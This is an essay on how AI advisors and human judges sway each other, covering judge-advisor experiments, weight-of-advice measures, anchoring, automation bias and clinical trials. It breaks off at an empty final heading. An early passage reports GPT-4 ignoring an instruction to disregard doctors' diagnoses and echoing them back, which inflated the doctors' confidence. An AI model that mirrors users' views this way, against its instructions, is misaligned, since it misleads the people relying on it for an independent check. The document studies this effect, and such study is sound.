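# How AI advisors and human decision makers distort each other's independent judgment

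## The judge-advisor experiment and what it measures

People often consult an AI system before making a decision, and AI systems often receive a person's opinion before answering. Either way, one party's opinion can pull the other's answer toward it, so the two agree more often than if they had worked alone. Psychologists have long studied this influence between people in laboratory judge-advisor experiments. The advisor gives an opinion, and the judge makes the final decision. Either can be a person or an AI.

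In medical diagnosis, doctors and AI can each influence the other's judgment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Each doctor named three possible diagnoses, and the model listed five. One group of 27 doctors read the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and could revise them after reading the reply. Doctors who read the model's analysis first scored 85% of the available points, and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources.

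The designers wanted two independent analyses of each case, so they instructed the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but it did not do so reliably. In a random sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first and 3% of cases where the model went first. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, with 29 cases per group. The 3% is also oddly low for doctors who had the model's list in front of them, so there is reason for some caution about the size of the gap. Still, 97% of the doctors who went first agreed that the AI's recommendations had raised their confidence in their own diagnoses, which may be partly because the model was repeating those diagnoses.

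Everett and colleagues suspect that the doctors who read the model's analysis first relied on it too, but their trial couldn't measure how much, because those doctors never recorded an independent answer. For the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the AI's reply and fell in 8%. Those figures describe changes in accuracy rather than how far each doctor moved toward the AI's answer, which is what the judge-advisor experiment measures.

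### Three stages and one ratio

The judge-advisor experiment takes its name from Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In the standard form, the judge works alone to give an initial answer to a question, then sees the advisor's answer to the same question and answers again. The judge is free to ignore the advice, adopt it or settle anywhere between.

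Yaniv (2004) ran a typical version in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Students estimated the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then answered the same questions again while the screen showed their first estimate beside that of an anonymous "advisor K" or "advisor D". Nobody told them the correct answers, and they earned a bonus for accuracy.

The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from initial answer to advice that the final answer covers:

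weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a judge first estimates 100, the advisor says 160, and the judge settles on 118. The judge has moved 18 of the 60 units between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 18/60 = 0.30. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the initial answer, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway to the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the first estimate. In Yaniv's sample question about the Suez Canal, the judge had guessed 1905 and the advisor 1830. A final answer of 1885 would cover 20 of those 75 years, a weight of about 0.27.

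### How people treat advice from people

That figure, 0.27, is also the mean weight Yaniv found across 30 judges. The advice came from random students in an earlier study, so the judges had no reason to think their advisors less informed than themselves, and the advisors' average error was slightly smaller (49.6 years against 56.1). Yet 28 of the 30 judges gave the advice a mean weight below one half. Even this limited use of advice reduced the judges' average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. The better-informed half of the judges gave advice less weight than the rest, 0.20 against 0.33. In a second study, with 48 judges, the better-informed half also gave the least weight to advice far from their own estimates, 0.17 against 0.33 for advice close to them.

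Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, use the term egocentric discounting for people's tendency to give their own opinion more weight than an advisor's. Their judges could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Advisors' reputations formed quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

Judges also respond to things other than the information in the advice. Sniezek and Buckley found that judges relied more on advisors who expressed high confidence. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then withdrew feedback and offered advice. Judges shifted about 20 to 30% of the way toward the advice. They took more from advisors with more experience than themselves, but even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to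 reject help entirely. *Taking advice* also reports that experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and interprets this as sharing responsibility for a risky decision. A weight of 0.3 may therefore partly reflect reluctance to refuse help and a wish to share blame, as well as the judge's view of who is likely to be right.

Later work has not changed the overall picture. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. They found that judges in estimation tasks moved, on average, about one third of the distance to the advice. Judges moved further when the task was hard. Most of these judges were students or other laypeople who worked alone, with anonymous advisors and small sums at stake, so their situation was rather different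 from that of a doctor with a patient waiting.

Yaniv attributes the discounting to unequal information, since judges know the reasons behind their own estimate but see only a number from the advisor. He also considers vanity and commitment to past decisions, but finds them less convincing because his judges answered in private, had a financial incentive to be accurate and never had to defend an estimate.

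### Where the ratio fails

When the advice equals the judge's initial answer, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined, so researchers have to drop those cases. This loses information, because agreement can change a judge's confidence without changing the answer. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* points out that when a good advisor's advice largely matches the judge's initial opinion, the judge's best guess hardly moves. The paper therefore asks judges how probable they think each possible answer is, before and after advice, which also captures changes in confidence.

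The weight can be misleading when the advice is close to the judge's initial answer. If the initial answer is 100, the advice 102 and the final answer 104, the weight is 2, although the judge changed very little. Yaniv treats the measure as well defined only when the final answer falls between the other two, as it did in over 95% of his cases. Researchers often set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. This counts a judge who moved away from the advice as one who ignored it, which would hide such movement in a study of people who distrust their advisor.

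Different behaviour can also produce the same mean weight. Three judges who ignore the advice and one who adopts it completely have a mean weight of 0.25, as do four judges who each move a quarter of the way towards it. Both kinds of behaviour are common. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) draws on four earlier experiments in which judges picked one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other mixture in the rest.

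A deeper problem with the ratio is that it needs an initial answer, and asking for one may make the judge cling to it. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) reports an experiment that at first seems to confirm this. Students estimated the calories in various foods. One group gave an initial estimate and then saw five estimates by other people. A second group saw a letter in place of the food's name, so that they could not form their own opinion, and six estimates by people who had known what the food was. The first group kept their initial answer in 52.5% of cases and missed the true value by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for the second group.

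In a follow-up, the researchers stopped asking for initial estimates, and the gap stayed the same (76 calories against 66). Knowing the name of the food was enough to produce it. People seem to form a private estimate whether or not anybody asks for one, so the opinion itself is a more likely cause than the act of asking. But Kämmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which judges who had not made their own estimate ended up closer to the advice. I think these findings together suggest that recording an initial answer somewhat reduces the weight people give to advice, though nobody has established by how much.

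 That matters for comparisons with everyday use of AI, where many people consult the system before they have formed a view.

Researchers can compare groups instead of asking each person for an initial answer. If people without advice average 100, and similar people who see the advice 160 average 118, the group average has moved 0.30 of the way toward the advice, though no individual's shift is known. A comparison group is also useful in the three-stage design, because some judges would revise their answer on a second look even without advice, and all of that movement is counted in the formula as the advisor's influence.

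### Yes-or-no choices

When a decision is yes or no, such as whether to admit a patient, the judge cannot move partway toward the advice. Researchers instead measure how often the judge switches to the advisor's answer after an initial disagreement. If the judge and advisor initially disagree on 50 of 200 cases, and the judge switches in 15 of them, the switching rate is 15/50 = 0.30. This rate excludes the 150 cases of initial agreement, as does the weight of advice.

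Weight of advice and switching rate measure different things, even when the numbers look alike. A judge can have an average weight of 0.30 by moving partway toward the advice every time, while a switching rate of 0.30 means the judge reversed some answers and kept the rest. The switching rate also doesn't change when a judge keeps an answer but becomes much less sure of it. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of egocentric discounting in choice tasks than in numerical estimation, and in one experiment people who forecast whether a share price would rise or fall relied on their advisors more than the advisors' records warranted. The one-third baseline therefore applies to numerical estimates and shouldn't be assumed for every decision.

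### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when a value people have already seen pulls their estimate toward it more than the information in that value justifies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1974, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number shown, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen a 10 and 45 percent among people who had seen a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

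The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so the entire shift toward it was anchoring. A shift toward advice is harder to interpret, because an advisor usually knows something and a sensible judge should adjust their estimate in response. Separating the justified part of the shift from the excess requires a standard for how much weight the advice deserved.

A judge-advisor experiment also contains two possible anchors, the advice and the judge's own initial answer. Egocentric discounting could be anchoring on the initial answer, but Yaniv's explanation, that judges know their own reasons and not the advisor's, predicts much the same behaviour. Which anchor comes first depends on when the judge sees the advice. The doctors who read GPT-4's analysis at the outset started from its list, while the others started from their own.

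### An AI as advisor and as judge

An AI can be either the advisor or the judge. As an advisor, it proposes a diagnosis, forecast or grade, and a person decides. As a judge, it makes the final decision after receiving a person's opinion, as when a model assigns the final score to an essay that a teacher has already marked. Research has concentrated on the advisor role, but even there, *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) found that nobody had yet reviewed the work on AI and human advisors across disciplines.

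The AI and the human can influence each other whichever of them is the advisor. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 was always the advisor, but the doctors' opinions still appear to have shaped its advice before they received it. An experiment that records only the doctor's initial and final answers would miss this influence because it doesn't test whether the doctor affected the advice. To detect it, researchers need to know what advice the model would have given from the case alone.

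Researchers can easily give an AI model a case in one conversation, and the same case plus a person's opinion in a fresh one. The second conversation contains no trace of the first answer, so the first answer can't influence the second. But a model's answers vary from run to run, as Everett and colleagues saw when identical cases produced different diagnoses. A single pair of answers may differ by chance, so a fair measurement requires repeating each condition many times.

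The figures for human advisors may not apply to AI advisors. If Yaniv is right that judges discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it, people may well discount a language model's advice less when it comes with a fluent argument, and give it more than a third of the weight.

### Separate judgments and uncorrelated errors

Judgments are separate when each party forms its answer without seeing the other's, which one can check by looking at who saw what, and when. In the trial, the doctors who went first answered without seeing the model's answers, but the model received their diagnoses in the same message as the case. Its answers were therefore not separate from theirs, even though it was instructed to disregard the diagnoses.

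In Yaniv's third study, a computer generated each piece of advice by raising or lowering the judge's own initial estimate by 15 to 75 years, so that half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. None of the 76 judges realized this. They gave the advice mean weights between 0.23 and 0.38, depending on how much they knew and how far the advice was from their estimate, much as other judges had treated real advice. Their average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4, whereas real advice had cut errors by about a fifth in the two earlier studies. The weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, and it is much the same whether or not the advice adds information.

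Two parties' errors are uncorrelated when knowing that one is wrong on a case, or wrong in a certain direction, does not help predict whether the other is. Judging separately does not guarantee this. Yaniv describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and random error. Averaging two separate estimates shrinks the random error, but if both parties tend to guess 20 years too late, their average will tend to be 20 years too late as well. An earlier model of advice taking by Soll and Larrick, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, has one parameter for the difference in ability between judge and advisor and another for how far their judgments contain the same information. A doctor and a language model may both have learned about a disease from the same textbook descriptions. If a patient's symptoms do not fit those descriptions, both can reach the same wrong diagnosis without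 consulting each other. The more often this happens, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

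## When following advice is a distortion and when it is good sense

A sensible judge moves toward good advice, so we can call a shift a distortion only if we have some idea of how far the judge should have moved. For numerical estimates, a simple benchmark assumes that the judge's and the advisor's estimates are both unbiased, meaning that neither person nor AI tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent.

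### The best weight for advice

Suppose the judge gives the advice a weight w and the initial answer the remaining 1 − w. The error in the final answer is then (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the advisor's error. With independent errors, its variance (the average squared error) is

(1 − w)² × judge's error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

and this is smallest when

w = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

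Bednarik and Schultze reach the same weight by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution and calculating which true value would make the two estimates most likely.

If the spread (standard deviation) of a person's errors is 10 and that of an AI's errors is 5, the variances are 100 and 25, so the best weight on the AI's advice is 100/125 = 0.8. If the person first answers 100 and the AI answers 120, the best final answer is 116. Answers weighted this way have an error spread of about 4.5, smaller than that of either party alone.

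| Weight of advice | Final answer | Error spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 116 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 120 | 5.0 |

Following the AI too little is a much worse mistake here than following it too much. A judge who moves about a third of the way toward the AI's answer, as people typically do with human advice, does much worse than one who copies it. With an advisor this good, copying is close to the best policy, even though it looks like giving up one's judgment.

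The same formula gives a best weight of about 0.56 for the advice that Yaniv's students received, if the average errors of judges and advisors are used as estimates of their error spreads. That is roughly twice the 0.27 that the students gave it. The figure is only approximate because students who learned the same history probably share some errors, but it suggests that they gave the advice too little weight.

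Judges rarely know the two variances, so Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when a judge gets the ratio between them wrong, for instance by overrating their own relative ability by a factor of three. In the example above, that judge would give the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8, and the error spread would rise from 4.5 to about 5.2. That is still better than a plain average, though slightly worse than adopting the AI's answer. A rough idea of who is better is enough to gain most of the benefit.

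The case is harder when the judge has good reason to believe something false. Suppose a trustworthy source says the AI's error spread is 5 when it is really 20. The judge then gives the advice a weight of 0.8 and ends up with an error spread of 16, far worse than ignoring the AI, despite having weighed the available information correctly. It makes sense to count a shift as a distortion only where it departs from the best weight given what the judge had reason to believe. By that standard, clinging to an initial answer is also a distortion when it gives the advice less than that weight.

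The benchmark is limited because the best weight for advice changes when the advisor and the decision maker share errors, and because error variance can't be calculated for decisions that have no right answer.

### Four reasons for ending up near the advice

Suppose we know only that a person changed an estimate from 100 to 116 after seeing the AI's estimate of 120. The person may have anchored on the AI's number or, if the advice was wrong, shown automation bias by accepting it because it came from a machine. The AI's reasons may also have persuaded the person, or the person may have justifiably deferred to an advisor with a better record. These explanations can overlap, and telling any two of them apart usually requires a further comparison.

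A property valuer might value a flat at 300,000, see a program's estimate of 360,000, and settle on 350,000, even though the program's record is no better than the valuer's. The valuer may be anchoring on the number or trusting software too much. Presenting the same estimate as a colleague's, with the same record, would help to tell which. If the number itself caused the shift, the valuer should still move towards it when it comes from a colleague.

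Suppose the program also points out that the kitchen is new, which is a valid reason for a higher price. A valuer who has seen a high figure can also start looking for evidence that supports it, and so give the kitchen too much weight. To tell persuasion from anchoring, one could mention the kitchen to other valuers without showing them the 360,000 figure.

Automation bias and persuasion are hard to separate when the argument is weak. A valuer might accept a weak justification from an AI advisor that they would have challenged from a trainee. Presenting the same text under a trainee's name would show how much of its influence came from the argument and how much from the source.

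Persuasion can also be hard to tell from justified deference because a cue that is uninformative in an experiment may be informative elsewhere. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's model GPT-5.1. Some participants also saw the separate verdicts that the model reached from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. When these agreed, participants followed the overall advice more often. The researchers describe the visible agreement as a persuasive cue. It was uninformative in this experiment because they had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Outside the laboratory, though, agreement between two assessments of different evidence is often a good sign, so participants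 who didn't know how the cars had been chosen had a sound reason to give it weight.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify as either automation bias or justified deference. Across five experiments, access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Participants sought the advice less and answered more accurately when the researchers rewarded accuracy, which suggests that part of the original deference was carelessness. Still, someone who believes that AI systems are generally reliable could defend deferring to one. To test whether it mattered that the advice was labeled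 as coming from an AI, researchers would need to present the same wrong answers as coming from a human.

The remaining pair, anchoring and justified deference, has produced an actual dispute.

### Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, argue that people anchor on AI predictions. Their model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence. Under this rule, a person predicting whether a student will pass or fail should multiply three ratios, which measure how strongly their prior belief, the student's details and the AI's prediction each favour a pass. To model bias, Rastogi and colleagues raise each ratio to a power. The power on the AI's prediction, β, is 1 when the person gives the prediction its proper weight and above 1 when they anchor on it.

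Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, reasoning that agreement rises with β. In their first experiment, 47 online workers practised on 15 student cases. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was that accurate. In the 36 test cases, the predictions shown were only 58.3% accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. The researchers conclude that more time helps people adjust away from the anchor.

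A second experiment, with 479 participants, included a group that worked without AI. Both this group and the AI scored around 60%. AI advice reduced accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. The group without AI got 61.8% of these cases right, while the groups with AI advice got between 36% and 44%. Yet overall accuracy was about the same in every group, at 61 to 62%.

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Jason Collins (2025) argues that the workers' reliance on the AI was reasonable rather than biased, because they had heard it was 85% accurate and their practice confirmed it. Anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong, but the same reliance helped the workers when the AI was right, which is why overall accuracy barely changed. Collins also notes that disagreement with the AI is a poor measure of adjustment, because a person may defer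 to the AI unless there is a clear reason not to, which involves no adjustment.

A calculation with Rastogi and colleagues' own model supports him. Suppose a participant's reading of the student's details favours "fail" by 3 to 1, and the AI predicts "pass". If the AI is 85% accurate, its prediction favours "pass" by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. The combined odds are 1.9 to 1 for "pass", so an unbiased participant should follow the AI. If its true accuracy is 60%, the prediction favours "pass" by only 1.5 to 1, and the participant should stay with "fail". Now suppose the participant believed the researchers' figure of 85%. A researcher who used the true figure of 60% to explain that participant's beliefs would need a β of about 4.3, which would look like severe anchoring.

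The effect of time supports Rastogi and colleagues better, since the stated accuracy was the same at 10 seconds as at 25. But extra time also lets people study the student's details, and someone who has had little time to do so has good reason to follow an AI that seems reliable. Rastogi and colleagues themselves describe insufficient adjustment as a possibly rational trade-off between time and accuracy, so "bias" is an awkward word for it.

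Collins is right that these experiments show the harm of following bad advice from a source that participants had reason to trust. But they don't rule out anchoring. Some participants may have given the AI more weight than even 85% accuracy would justify, or have been slow to revise their opinion of it as doubtful predictions accumulated. To find out, researchers would need to state the AI's accuracy truthfully, record each person's initial answer and confidence, and compare the final answer with the one Bayes' rule gives.

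Collins argues that the usual problem is too little reliance on AI. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. His argument is a fair warning against treating all reliance as a fault. But people and AI can do worse together because people follow the AI too rarely or because they follow it on the wrong cases, and these problems need different remedies.

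### Yes-or-no choices: trust and discrimination

With a yes-or-no question, an initial disagreement means that exactly one party is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat the judge's task as detecting which advice is correct, and borrow their measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the judge follows after an initial disagreement. The false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice that the judge follows after an initial disagreement. From these two rates they calculate

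discrimination ability = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination ability is zero when the judge follows correct and incorrect advice equally often. A negative response bias means a general tendency to accept advice, and a positive one a tendency to reject it.

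The next table compares three invented judges over 100 disagreements with an AI.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination ability | Response bias | Correct decisions if the AI is right in 60 | Correct decisions if the AI is right in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 64 | 70 |
| Trusting | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 70 | 64 |
| Discerning | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84 | 84 |

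If the wary judge only becomes more willing to accept advice, they become the trusting judge. Both rates rise and response bias changes, but discrimination ability stays at 1. This helps when the AI is right in most disagreements and hurts when it is wrong in most of them. The discerning judge does better in both situations. Berger and colleagues' model also shows that accepting more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

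The car-price experiment shows that greater trust in advice can easily look like better judgment. People who saw the separate verdicts and written explanations followed correct advice more often than people who saw only the overall advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%). But they also rejected incorrect advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). By the formulas, discrimination ability is about 0.31 without the additions and 0.38 with them, while response bias moves from −0.31 to −0.56. These values are only approximate because Mishra and colleagues recorded no initial answers, so their rates include cases where participants would have agreed with the AI anyway. The values still fit their conclusion that the additions mainly made people agree with the AI more, and that accuracy rose because the AI was right in three out of four cases.

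The rate at which people agree with an AI isn't enough on its own to determine whether following its advice distorted their judgment or was good sense. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Even counting how often a person follows wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice can be misleading about whether they rely on an AI too much. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the person's final answers match it on 88 of those 90 and on 9 of the 10 it gets wrong. The person is right 89 times but would have been right 90 times by copying the AI every time. This suggests that they should have relied on it slightly more, even though nine of their eleven errors came from following wrong advice.

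Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify this contradiction in the research and propose a way around it. They compare the judge with an ideal decision maker who, in each disagreement, chooses the answer more likely to be right given all the available information. They also calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real judge does. The gap between that score and the ideal decision maker's is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The rest of the judge's shortfall comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

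When Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, they found that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would have. This lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so telling them to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. The ideal is a high standard, and estimating it from limited data can exaggerate how well anyone could have done, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

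### Answering and checking

How much weight a person should give an AI's advice also depends on why their judgment is needed. If the goal is to produce the best answer, they should weight the advice by its quality. If the goal is to check the AI, they should give the advice no weight, because their view needs to be independent of the AI's answer.

In the earlier example, the person's unaided answer would be 100 and the AI's answer is 120, with error spreads of 10 and 5. This time the person sees the AI's answer first, unknowingly averages the two, and reports 110 as "my view". Someone then averages that 110 with the AI's 120 and gets 115. The AI's answer now has a total weight of 0.75, close to the ideal 0.8, and the error spread of such answers is about 4.5, almost the lowest possible.

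The reported 110 is worthless as an independent check because it already contains half of any error in the AI's answer, so the two will tend to agree even when the AI is badly wrong. If an organisation reviews every case where the person and the AI differ by more than 15, the real difference of 20 would trigger a review, but the reported difference of 10 would not. The organisation could recover the real difference by doubling the reported one, but only if it knew that the person had given the AI's answer half the weight.

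People seem not to notice how much advice shifts their own judgment. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) had 88 students date 100 historical events, with another student's estimates as advice. Half gave their own estimate before seeing the advice. The other half saw the advice first and then had to give the estimate they would have made without it. The first group's own estimates were 57 years from the advice and the second group's were 22, on a logarithmic average, which limits the influence of extreme guesses. The second group had been told to give the advice no weight, so they could hardly have been deferring on purpose. This makes the result much clearer evidence of distortion than agreement with a supposedly accurate AI.

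The students who saw the advice first also trusted it more. On average, they put the chance that the true date lay within a certain range around the advisor's estimate at 54.4%, compared with 48.8% in the other group. The range contained the true date for only 15 of the 100 events. Koehler and Beauregard call this effect an illusion of confirmation. People take the closeness of their own estimate to the advice as support for the advice, even though the advice produced much of that closeness. In an earlier experiment, the illusion appeared even when some participants first had to rate how much the advice had influenced them.

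Koehler and Beauregard also suggest that this contamination might sometimes improve accuracy, because it offsets people's habit of giving advice too little weight. It does so in the half-and-half example, but only because the AI is the better estimator. If the person and the AI both had an error spread of 10, the best weight on the AI's estimate would be 0.5, and the accidental 0.75 would raise the combined estimate's error spread from 7.1 to 7.9.

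The doctors who read GPT-4's analysis before writing their own faced the same trade-off. Reading it first did no visible harm to their diagnoses. But a hospital that wanted those diagnoses as a safeguard against the model's mistakes would have needed the doctors to write them before reading its analysis.

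## How AI advice moves people's answers when there is a right answer

In recent experiments, people gave AI advice weights from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with about a third for human advice in earlier research. The higher figures are due in good part to how the weights were calculated.

### The weight people give to AI advice

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people on a university course to play a city manager. Each participant forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, saw a recommendation, and forecast again. The researchers had fixed every recommended number in advance, but the screen attributed it to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to the city's AI and 0.55 to both the personal AI and the human expert.

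The data are too limited to show that this gap reflects a preference for the official system. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.79 for the city's AI and from about 0.36 to 0.71 for the other two. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so the tasks could explain the gap. When Liu and Sinchaisri calculated a weight of advice for each answer and averaged within and then across participants, the order reversed, with 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert.

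The higher figures come from fitting a single weight to all the revisions together, so the rounds with the largest disagreements influence the result most. If a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away (a weight of 0) and fully adopts advice that is 100 units away (a weight of 1), the average weight is 0.5, but the single best-fitting weight is 0.99. The difference between the two sets of results therefore suggests that participants moved a larger share of the way toward advice that was far from their own forecast. Yaniv's better-informed students did the opposite. Perhaps the forecasters knew so little about city administration that they took a large disagreement as a sign that their own guess was poor.

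In some rounds, participants saw both AI recommendations together. Their final forecasts then put a weight of 0.37 on the city's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. They had given their own forecast about the same weight when they saw only the city's AI.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed. Each person then saw one of two recommended portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise their own. OpenAI's models had generated both recommendations from the same product information, one aggressive and one conservative. The researchers placed every final portfolio on a scale from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The two groups' averages differed by about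 0.37, so about 37% of the difference in advice carried over into the final portfolios. Because assignment was random, comparing the groups cancels out any changes that people would have made without advice.

No single pension portfolio is right for everyone, because people want different amounts of risk. Portfolios can still be compared by their expected return relative to risk. The advice changed how much risk people took, but the two groups did not detectably differ on this measure.

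The 37% is also an average over people who behaved quite differently. About a fifth of participants didn't change their answers. Of those who did, 95% moved toward the recommendation, covering about half of the suggested change. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that people give more weight to a language model's advice when it comes with an argument, although a conversation would test that better than one fixed paragraph.

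### Correct answers lost to wrong advice

Even when people give AI advice moderate weight on average, it can make their answers much worse in the cases where it is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was a working system that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true percentage.

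In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave the same wrong classification as the AI. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone gave the same correct classification as the AI. By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage shrank, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because the classification changes only when an estimate crosses 25%, so a small shift can change it and a large improvement can leave it unchanged.

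The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk must be higher for an expert who is right and then sees a wrong prediction. But some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second look without AI. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear how many.

The missing comparison group also affects the estimate of influence. Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model of the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. But a fresh estimate and the AI's prediction both depend on the tissue in the image, so they would be correlated even if the expert never saw the AI's number. Some of the 0.44 is therefore probably not influence. The researchers describe all of it as anchoring, which goes further than their data allow, because a weight near one half may be roughly appropriate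 for the AI's prediction.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of how deliberate errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those whose advice was accurate throughout.

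*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI recommended a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited electrical muscle test results that did not appear in the case.

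The average loss across all six cases understates the loss on the three with wrong advice. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 23 points. But the trial had no group without AI. Accurate advice may have raised the comparison group's scores, so the gap may reflect the loss of that help as well as harm from wrong advice.

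In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points from the unaided level. Explanations did little to prevent this, as accuracy still fell by about nine points when the predictions came with them. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by just over four points.

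The largest drops in accuracy come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These drops aren't directly comparable with the pathologists' 7%, because they cover only the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, while the 7% covers every assessment.

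AI advice also moves people's answers outside medicine. Vaccaro and Waldo (2019), in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment*, ran experiments with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They showed online participants descriptions of defendants alongside altered COMPAS scores, and the participants' own risk ratings moved in the direction of the alteration.

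### When outcomes contradict the AI

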